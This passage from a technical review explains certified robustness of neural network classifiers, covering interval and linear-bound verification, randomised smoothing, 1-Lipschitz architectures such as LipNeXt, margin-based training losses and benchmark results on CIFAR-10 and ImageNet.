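If x is anywhere within 0.1 of 1, the first unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. The lead is then at least 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1, so the answer cannot change. In a larger network, a program calculates such intervals layer by layer, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network.

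The true minimum of the lead on this range is 0.3. The interval bound is too low because it combines the first unit's value at x = 0.9 with the second unit's value at x = 1.1, and no single input produces both. If x may vary by 0.15, the interval bound is 3 × 0.35 − 1.15 = −0.1 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.2. The interval method can certify any change below 0.125 here, which is half the true input margin of 0.25.

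The product of the layers' L-infinity constants also gives 0.125 at this input, so intervals are no better here. They certify larger changes than the product where some units are switched off. At x = 0.3 the other class leads by 0.3, and the first unit outputs zero until x exceeds 0.5. Intervals certify changes up to 0.225 because their bounds include the range where that unit is off, while the layer product is the same whether the unit is on or off and certifies only 0.3/4 = 0.075.

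### Linear bounds and case splits

The verification program α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, won that annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. When x is between 0.85 and 1.15, both units in the example are active and equal x − 0.5 and x exactly. Substituting these into the lead gives 2x − 1.5, whose minimum is the correct 0.2.

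A unit that can be either on or off within the region is harder to bound, because no straight line matches its output. The program instead uses two lines, one above the output throughout the region and one below it. Suppose we add 0.6 to the lead in the example and let x range from −0.5 to 1. The true minimum of the lead is then 0.1, at x = 0.5, but intervals give −0.4 and the best linear bounds give −0.07. At x = 0.5 the second unit outputs 0.5, while the line above it is at 0.67. This difference pushes the linear bound below zero, so the proof fails.

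*Branch and bound* fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both units output zero and the lead is 0.6. If x is at least 0, the second unit equals x exactly. The line (x − 0.5)/3 lies below the first unit, so the lead is at least 0.6 + (x − 0.5) − x = 0.1. This proves that the lead is positive in both cases.

If the bound for a case is negative, the program splits that case again. Once it has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear within the case and the program can find the exact minimum. Given enough time, it therefore either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which makes the method *complete*. But 30 undecided units can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. To reduce the number of splits, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent and uses the condition behind each split to tighten the bounds.

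A verifier checks one region at a time. To get a certified radius from these checks, Brau and colleagues suggest bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that can contain the largest safe radius.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with proving that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a small network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT, which is itself NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them.

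To encode the puzzle, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the formula holds when all these units output zero. Fractional inputs could also make them all zero, even if no true/false assignment satisfies the formula. To rule these inputs out, two more units per variable compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes all these quantities zero can therefore solve the puzzle.

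This shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is also in NP, because a linear program can quickly confirm a counterexample given which units are on and off.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition benchmark of this type with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. The largest of these networks would have 500 + 2 × 100 = 700 hidden units, and its variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many questions about trained networks are much easier.

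### Network sizes in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The networks in both competitions ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, in the ImageNet classifier VGG-16. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allowed changes to only a single pixel, so the network's size alone is a poor measure of their difficulty. The table shows the winner's results on five of the 2026 benchmarks. A question counts as settled if the program found either a proof or a counterexample.

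| Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |

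The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but each input is only five numbers, so a program can divide the input region into small pieces. The drone controller is tiny, yet only two programs settled all 80 questions about it, and the next best settled nine. Another benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their units are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the networks still compute the same function.

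The competition also gives an idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, uses linear bounds without branching. It proved 54 of the collision-avoidance properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the malware properties the two were nearly equal, at 120 and 121. SuperSimple proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, partly because the benchmark's creators had removed those that simple linear bounds could prove, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain some of its failures.

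Time limits on verification can make networks hard to compare. Ladner and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per test image on image networks trained to be easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, it certified 66.0% of the images for one network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The true share of images classified correctly and robustly is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. The unfinished images for the wider network alone took nearly 17 days of computing.

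Transformers are also difficult to verify, so one benchmark uses simplified ones. It consists of questions about two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, each with two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters, and a replacement for one standard component.

### A margin of votes

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions, not its internal structure. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and the original network, called the *base classifier*, classifies the result. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to predict under this noise.

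Let p_A be the winning class's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.326 for p = 0.99 and −2.326 for p = 0.01. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16.

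The proof rests on the worst case, the base classifier whose winning class loses votes fastest as the input changes. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that the winning class loses the most votes when its boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. With this boundary, a vote share of 0.99 means that the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 1.16 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cloud has to move that far before the share falls to one half, and at least that far for any other boundary with the same initial share.

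This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Each class has the score σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is its vote share. By the argument above, moving the input a distance d changes each score by at most d, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The top class's lead over any other class can therefore shrink by at most 2d, and half its lead over the runner-up is a certified radius. The factor is 2 rather than √2 because the bound applies to each score separately.

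For a linear base classifier the radius is exact. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (3, 1) lies 1.6 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, that distance is 3.2 standard deviations of the noise, so the winning class gets 99.93% of the votes and the formula gives 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6.

The formula contains neither the base classifier's score margins nor its slope. Smoothing can therefore certify a standard transformer, whose global Lipschitz constant is infinite. But a network with very large score margins gets no certificate if noise spreads its predictions over many classes.

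The certified changes are much smaller than the noise. An ImageNet picture for VGG-16 consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an L2 norm of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. A classifier that gives the right answer under 99% of such noise has a guarantee only for changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.16, because random noise spreads over all directions and has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one of them, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the worst direction. The L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.003, less than one brightness step.

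### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their algorithm first classifies a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and picks the class with the most votes. It then draws many more fresh copies, such as 100,000, and counts the votes for that class. It uses this count to calculate a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, and takes 1 minus this limit as an upper limit on p_B. The algorithm returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower limit) if the lower limit is above one half, and abstains otherwise.

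The second set of copies has to be fresh because the calculation treats the class as fixed in advance. Using the same votes to select the class and measure its share could make the share look too large by chance.

For example, suppose the classifier assigns the class to 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies and α is 0.001. The lower limit on the class's share is about 0.989, which gives a radius of 1.145 at σ = 0.5, slightly less than the 1.163 for a known share of 0.99. The failure probability α applies to each input separately. With 10,000 test images, the expected number of invalid limits is up to ten, and each may make the radius too large. The certificate applies to the exact vote over all noise, so a program that estimates the vote by sampling may occasionally return a different answer or abstain.

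Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the true share could be slightly below 1. The lower limit on the share is then α^(1/n), because a class with exactly this share would win all n votes with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99993, so the radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even for an image that lies much farther from the boundary.

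Additional copies raise this ceiling very slowly. Using a million copies takes ten times the computation but raises it only 14%, from 3.81σ to 4.35σ, and doubling it to 7.6σ would take more than 400 trillion copies. Greater confidence lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ when α is reduced from 0.001 to one in a million.

The other way to raise the ceiling is to use more noise. But noisier images are harder for the base classifier to recognise, so its vote shares fall. At some point the lower shares reduce the radius by more than the larger σ increases it.

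### Denoising and results on ImageNet

An ordinary image classifier performs poorly on very noisy images. Two remedies are to train it on noisy images or to place a denoiser in front of it. A *diffusion model* is a natural choice of denoiser because it generates images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so it has learned to remove this noise at many levels. A bad denoiser makes the radius smaller, but the guarantee stays valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

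*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model in this approach misestimates the noise it should remove, so the classifier receives images that differ systematically from its training images. The paper reports that training the classifier on the worst errors of this type significantly raises certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and claims the best results to date for L2 changes.

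The same paper says that a denoiser allows pretrained classifiers to be used "without significant performance degradation". Results from *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) make this look too optimistic, at least for strong noise. It combines a diffusion model with BEiT-large, a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its most accurate version on unattacked images reached 70%, 60% and 48%, apparently at increasing noise levels, so even the smallest drop was nearly 19 percentage points.

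Removing the noise in several random steps can introduce new variation into the votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* therefore also tests a version that denoises each noisy copy five times and takes a majority vote among the results. This increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unattacked images. Majority voting can have both effects. If each denoised version is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the majority of five is correct with probability 0.991, and the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 1.19. On a harder image, where each version is correct with probability only 0.4, voting lowers the probability to 0.32.

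All of this further slows a method that is already slow. A certificate from 100,000 copies takes 100,000 runs of the classifier and at least as many of the denoiser. At 1,000 copies per second, for example, one image would take 100 seconds, and using five denoised versions of every copy would take more than eight minutes. Predictions without a large certified radius need fewer copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, say that smoothing takes hundreds to thousands of runs per prediction, which they consider too slow for real-time use. Their method, which rejects suspicious inputs instead of classifying them robustly, ran 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet.

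Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit need only one run per certificate and have no failure probability from sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to more than a billion parameters on ImageNet in *LipNeXt*. Smoothing still has the advantage of working with almost any existing classifier, including one that its user can only query.

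## Certified accuracy measured on image benchmarks

Brau and colleagues point out that certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images whose score margin, measured from the true class, exceeds √2 · L · ε, because the margin theorem divides that margin by √2 · L. For a network with L = 1, this threshold is 0.20 at ε = 36/255, 0.40 at 72/255, 0.60 at 108/255 and 1.41 at ε = 1.

If the network's design fixes L, every test image whose margin training raises above the threshold adds to the certified accuracy. Maximising margins then gives a formal guarantee, which it did not do for the speech recognisers or ordinary deep networks. The design must keep L small without erasing the differences between classes, and training must produce margins above the threshold.

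### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A 1-Lipschitz network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which is guaranteed if every layer meets the same limit. The simplest way to build one is to divide every weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this can shrink the scores drastically. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second. Its spectral norm is 2, so after the division it leaves the first number unchanged and reduces the second to a quarter. After ten such layers the second number is about a million times smaller, and the scores barely reflect any class difference that depended on it.

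Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. Applying ReLU between the matrices can still shorten a vector, as when it turns (−3, 2) into (0, 2) and removes almost half of the length. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which preserves length because it only sorts numbers in pairs, turning (−3, 2) into (2, −3).

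Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of making the weights orthogonal. One is to add to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only if W is orthogonal. Because training minimizes this penalty and the classification loss together, the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. If each of 32 layers can still lengthen a vector by 5%, L may be as high as 4.8, so the certificate has to use a computed value of L.

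A related approach leaves L unconstrained but includes it in the loss, so training reduces it. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a residual network called LiResNet, which makes each block linear to avoid the loose bounds of ordinary residual networks. For example, if a block computes −0.5x, adding the bounds for the block (0.5) and its shortcut (1) gives 1.5, but together they compute 0.5x, which has a constant of 0.5. Because the sum of two linear functions is linear, a program can estimate the constant of the sum directly.

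The second way is parameterisation. Training adjusts a matrix V without any constraint, and a formula converts V into an orthogonal weight matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is the single column (3, 4), then W has the rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). W maps (3, 4) to (−3, −4) and leaves (4, −3) unchanged, so it is a reflection. Any other non-zero column also gives a reflection, so gradient descent can change V freely.

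Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues use the Fourier transform to split the convolution into one matrix for each spatial frequency, then apply their formula to each matrix. Two earlier designs, SOC and LOT, approximate orthogonal matrices in repeated steps. SOC's approximation can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1, and Lai and colleagues saw LOT lose orthogonality for some starting weights. Either problem would make the computed radius too large. Their formula avoids the repeated steps, but a single layer of this type cannot represent every orthogonal matrix.

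Some designs require only a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. AOL, short for "almost orthogonal layer", rescales the columns of the weight matrix so that this limit holds, and training then tends to make the matrix nearly orthogonal. *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library of these layers, notes that most of them make training computationally demanding.

### LipNeXt

The third way to keep the weight matrix W orthogonal is to change the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, after which W is generally no longer orthogonal. The modified optimiser instead multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so W stays orthogonal throughout training. Hu and colleagues used this method in January 2026 to train LipNeXt.

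The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, which is slow to compute. Training steps in large networks are small, so LipNeXt approximates the exponential with I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. In two dimensions, a step of 0.03 radians computed this way lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. Over 10,000 steps, this error would grow to 0.1%. To correct it, LipNeXt replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

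LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to a single channel (one of the feature maps that make up a layer) preserves all lengths only if its only non-zero entry is 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the picture, wrapping pixels around to the opposite edge, and may reverse its sign. The theorem holds only when the filter is small compared with the picture. On a row of three pixels, for example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. For a three-pixel filter, any row of at least five pixels is long enough.

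LipNeXt mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions. It applies an orthogonal matrix before the shift and its inverse afterwards, so that successive layers shift different combinations of channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.0% to 62.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered them to 79.0% and 67.4%, possibly because this discards information about the original positions.

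LipNeXt's design makes very large networks practical. On the same eight graphics processors, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while Lai and colleagues' BRONet took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million. LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at a higher precision.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

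Training cannot increase the margins of a 1-Lipschitz network by scaling up the weights, so the loss strongly affects which images receive large margins. The hinge loss for each image is the amount by which its margin falls short of √2 · L · ε. If this threshold is 0.20, a margin of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05, and any margin above 0.20 gives a loss of zero.

Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · L · c to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the desired radius, and then apply cross-entropy. An image then counts as correct only if its original margin is large enough to certify radius c. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but useless as a classifier. A milder tradeoff between robustness and accuracy appeared on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A 16-layer network reached 96.4% accuracy and a median certified radius of at least 0.029.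 A version with c = 0.1 and a modified downsampling step had a median certified radius above 0.08 but only 86% accuracy.

Later losses also divide the scores by a *temperature*, t. Suppose a two-class problem has one correctly classified image with a margin of 0.2 and one misclassified image with a margin of −0.2. With t = 1, the misclassified image affects the next training step only 1.2 times as strongly as the other, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already positive. With t = 1/32, the factor is about 600, so training concentrates on correcting errors. A higher temperature therefore favours certified accuracy at large radii over accuracy on unaltered images.

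Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that dividing the scores by t is the same as multiplying L by 1/t, so a network with L = 1 and t = 1/32 trains like one with L = 32 and no temperature. They choose L to make the network well calibrated, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. After each pass through the data, they measure the network's overconfidence on separate images and tighten or relax L accordingly. In one experiment, networks trained with L near 32 were well calibrated. Calibrating a finished network with L = 1 required multiplying its scores by only about 1.85, which leaves its certified radii unchanged. The limit on L affects what the network learns, and rescaling the scores after training cannot reproduce this effect.

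*GloRo*, the method of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), adds an extra class that stands for abstention. If j is the predicted class, the extra class has the score

the largest value of fᵢ + ε · Kⱼᵢ over all rivals i,

where fᵢ is the rival's score and Kⱼᵢ is an upper limit on how fast j's lead over i can shrink. For example, let the top two scores be 2.0 and 1.7, with K = 1.41 and ε = 0.141. The extra class scores 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, so the network returns its answer. If the runner-up had 1.85, the extra class would have 2.05 and the network would abstain. Every answer other than abstention is provably stable within ε. Training with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, therefore raises certified accuracy directly.

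With many classes, GloRo's training can be inefficient because the extra class depends only on the competing class that most threatens the prediction, and training against that class may let another take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that, during the first 100 epochs, the most threatening class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-10.

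Their loss, EMMA, therefore raises every rival's score at once, by the smaller of ε · K and the true class's current lead over that rival. Suppose the true class scores 2.0, two rivals score 1.8 and 1.0, and ε · K is 0.7. EMMA raises the first rival to 2.0, level with the true class, and the second to 1.7. It leaves the score of any rival already ahead unchanged. The required radius starts small and grows as the network improves. LipNeXt uses this loss.

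Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin, and prove that low capacity raises the smallest achievable margin loss. If the loss keeps rewarding larger margins, training can use much of this capacity on images whose margins are already large enough. Their *logit annealing* loss reduces the reward once an image's margin is well above the target, so training can focus on the other images.

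### Results on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier designs. The generated images in the table are extra training images made by a diffusion model, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. SLL is a residual design with a built-in Lipschitz limit.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
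| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
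| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among models trained without generated images, LipNeXt leads at every radius except the largest, 108/255. AOL and SLL are both ahead there, although Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception. AOL certifies 49.0% of the images at that radius, or 68% of those it classifies correctly. The larger LipNeXt certifies only 51% of its correct answers, although it classifies many more images correctly. AOL's advantage may come from its training loss rather than its layers, because Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, added the temperature to the loss specifically to do better at large radii.

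Training on generated images improved accuracy more than most design changes did. It raised the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. Seven other designs trained with generated images, not including AOL, all had certified accuracies between 52.2% and 54.5% at radius 108/255, so the choice of orthogonal layer made little difference once training data were plentiful.

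Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of this size requires doubling the set again, which is demanding even with generated images. The gains must eventually level off because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

As of October 2026, LipNeXt still appears to have the best results for deterministic L2 certificates on these benchmarks. In July, Chiron and colleagues described their accuracy and robustness as competitive but did not claim a record.

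### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is much harder because it has 1,000 classes and larger images. For each LipNeXt size, Hu and colleagues trained one network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
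| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, it leads BRONet without generated images by 3.6 points, but leads BRONet with them by only 0.5 points, even though LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. Generated images might also improve LipNeXt on ImageNet, as they did on CIFAR-10.

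In further tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, but required about 16 times as many parameters. With the width held at 2,048 channels, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but increasing it to 128 layers raised accuracy only to 26.8%. Among networks with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers worked best.

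### The trade between clean and certified accuracy

The two-billion-parameter network trained for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for 36/255. Some loss is unavoidable if images of different classes lie close together. For example, if two images of different classes are 0.2 apart, a classifier that gets both right cannot certify both at a radius above 0.1. However, Hu, Zou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that on many standard data sets a classifier could in principle be correct and robust on every image.

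They suspect that limited capacity is part of the reason. They cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary needs d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of values in an input (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The gains from wider networks on ImageNet fit this explanation, but more capacity is not always enough. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set.

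Part of the gap may also come from loose certificates. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so a better proof can raise it without changing the network. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a verification method that improved certified accuracy by 2–11.5% over an earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN, on networks trained with a Lipschitz penalty. Such methods take longer than the single run that the margin theorem requires.

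### One data set, one norm and one radius

A certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 means that 8,170 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are correctly classified and provably remain so under any change with an L2 norm below 0.141. By Hoeffding's inequality, certified accuracy on new images from the same source is at least about 80.5% at 95% confidence, provided that nobody used the test images to choose the network. This figure does not carry over to other data. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt design, trained without generated images, reaches a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at this radius, 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. The network can still compute a valid radius for any image, but the radius may be small and the predicted class wrong.

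Results in different norms are not directly comparable either. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 65.08% for L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 and 35.84% for changes of up to 8/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% is for L2 changes of up to 108/255, a guarantee that neither implies nor follows from the L-infinity guarantee at 2/255. The L2 guarantee covers a change of up to 108 brightness steps in one colour value, while the L-infinity guarantee allows at most two steps per value. But the L-infinity guarantee covers a two-step change in all 3,072 values at once, which has an L2 norm of 0.435, slightly above the L2 limit of 108/255 (0.424).

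Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows, by about 13 percentage points for each additional 36/255 in the largest LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at one radius gives no lower bound on certified accuracy at a larger one, and the ranking of networks can change with the radius, as it does for AOL and LipNeXt.

The same certificates extend to other tasks, where accuracy is measured differently. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but a single limit applies to the attacker's change to the whole picture. The squared radii of the pixels that change class can sum to no more than the square of that limit. If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.5 could alter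 the class of at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 pixels. Their program computes such bounds for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing in their measurements.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

No network in these tables is a transformer. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, and its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the layer's slope depends on how large the tokens are.

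For example, suppose three tokens are the numbers x, a and −a. A simple attention layer replaces x with a weighted average of the three, using weights proportional to e^(x·x), e^(x·a) and e^(−x·a). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and about 6,700 for a = 100. Since a can be any number, the slope has no upper limit across all inputs. Even if the tokens are bounded, the slope here can grow with the square of the bound.

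Replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances gives it a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues note that the known bound on this constant gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer compares only the directions of the tokens. It also replaces the normalisation layers, whose slope can become extremely large when a token's values are nearly equal. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried some Lipschitz versions of attention, and none came close to the certified accuracy of LiResNet. LipNeXt keeps the general layout of modern transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

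## Attack tests of margin-trained image and speech classifiers

Researchers have also trained deep networks for large input margins without limiting the Lipschitz constant. These networks have no certificate, so their developers attacked them and counted the images the networks still classified correctly. The resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, and later attacks drastically reduced it for some networks.

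### A loss that estimates the distance to the boundary

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance from an input x to the boundary with a rival class i as

(f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖,

where f_y is the true class's score and ∇ is the slope with respect to the input. The loss penalises each training example by the amount its estimated distance falls short of a target.

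This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, with slopes in place of weights. In a deep network, it is correct only if the slope at x stays constant up to the boundary. Suppose the true class leads by 1, and the lead shrinks by 0.1 per unit of distance over the first 0.5 units and by 5 per unit after that. The formula gives a distance of 1/0.1 = 10, but the boundary is only 0.69 away. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate avoids this error by using the steepest slope in the neighbourhood.

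Some training details make the estimate even less reliable as a distance. Elsayed and colleagues treat the slope as a constant when they update the weights, so each update changes the lead without directly reducing the slope. On MNIST, they also set the target distance to 200 or 1,000. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two MNIST images are at most 28 apart in the L2 norm, so a network that separates the classes can't have a true L2 input margin of 200. Larger estimates therefore keep lowering the loss even when only an estimation error could produce them.

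Elsayed and colleagues tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and with a version that takes several smaller steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and changes computed on a different network from the one tested, the best margin-trained network classified 90% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 67% for a network trained with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, where the attacker used the tested network itself and took a single step of 0.1, the accuracies were 44% and 33%.

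The 33% accuracy is suspiciously high for a network with no defence. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked an ordinary Inception-v3, the same design, with the multi-step method and succeeded on every image, with an average L-infinity change of about 0.011. Even if the two groups scaled the pixel values differently, the true accuracy of an ordinary Inception-v3 at 0.1 is probably close to zero. The single-step attack therefore missed many adversarial inputs, and the 44% may be inflated in the same way.

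### Moving the boundary itself

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *MMA Training* that methods based on such linear estimates, including that of Elsayed and colleagues, had "not achieved strong robustness so far". Their Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training searches for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. For each correctly classified training image, an attack finds a direction in which the classifier's answer changes, and bisection along that direction locates the point of change. Training then lowers the loss at that point.

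Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable step of this kind increases the input margin if it is taken at the boundary point nearest the input. For example, suppose the true class's lead after a change of size z is 2 − 4z, so the boundary is at z = 0.5. Changing the lead to 2.4 − 4z raises it from 0 to 0.4 at that point and moves the boundary to 0.6. Doubling all the scores instead gives a lead of 4 − 8z and leaves the boundary at 0.5. In practice, the search may miss the nearest boundary point, in which case the theorem does not apply.

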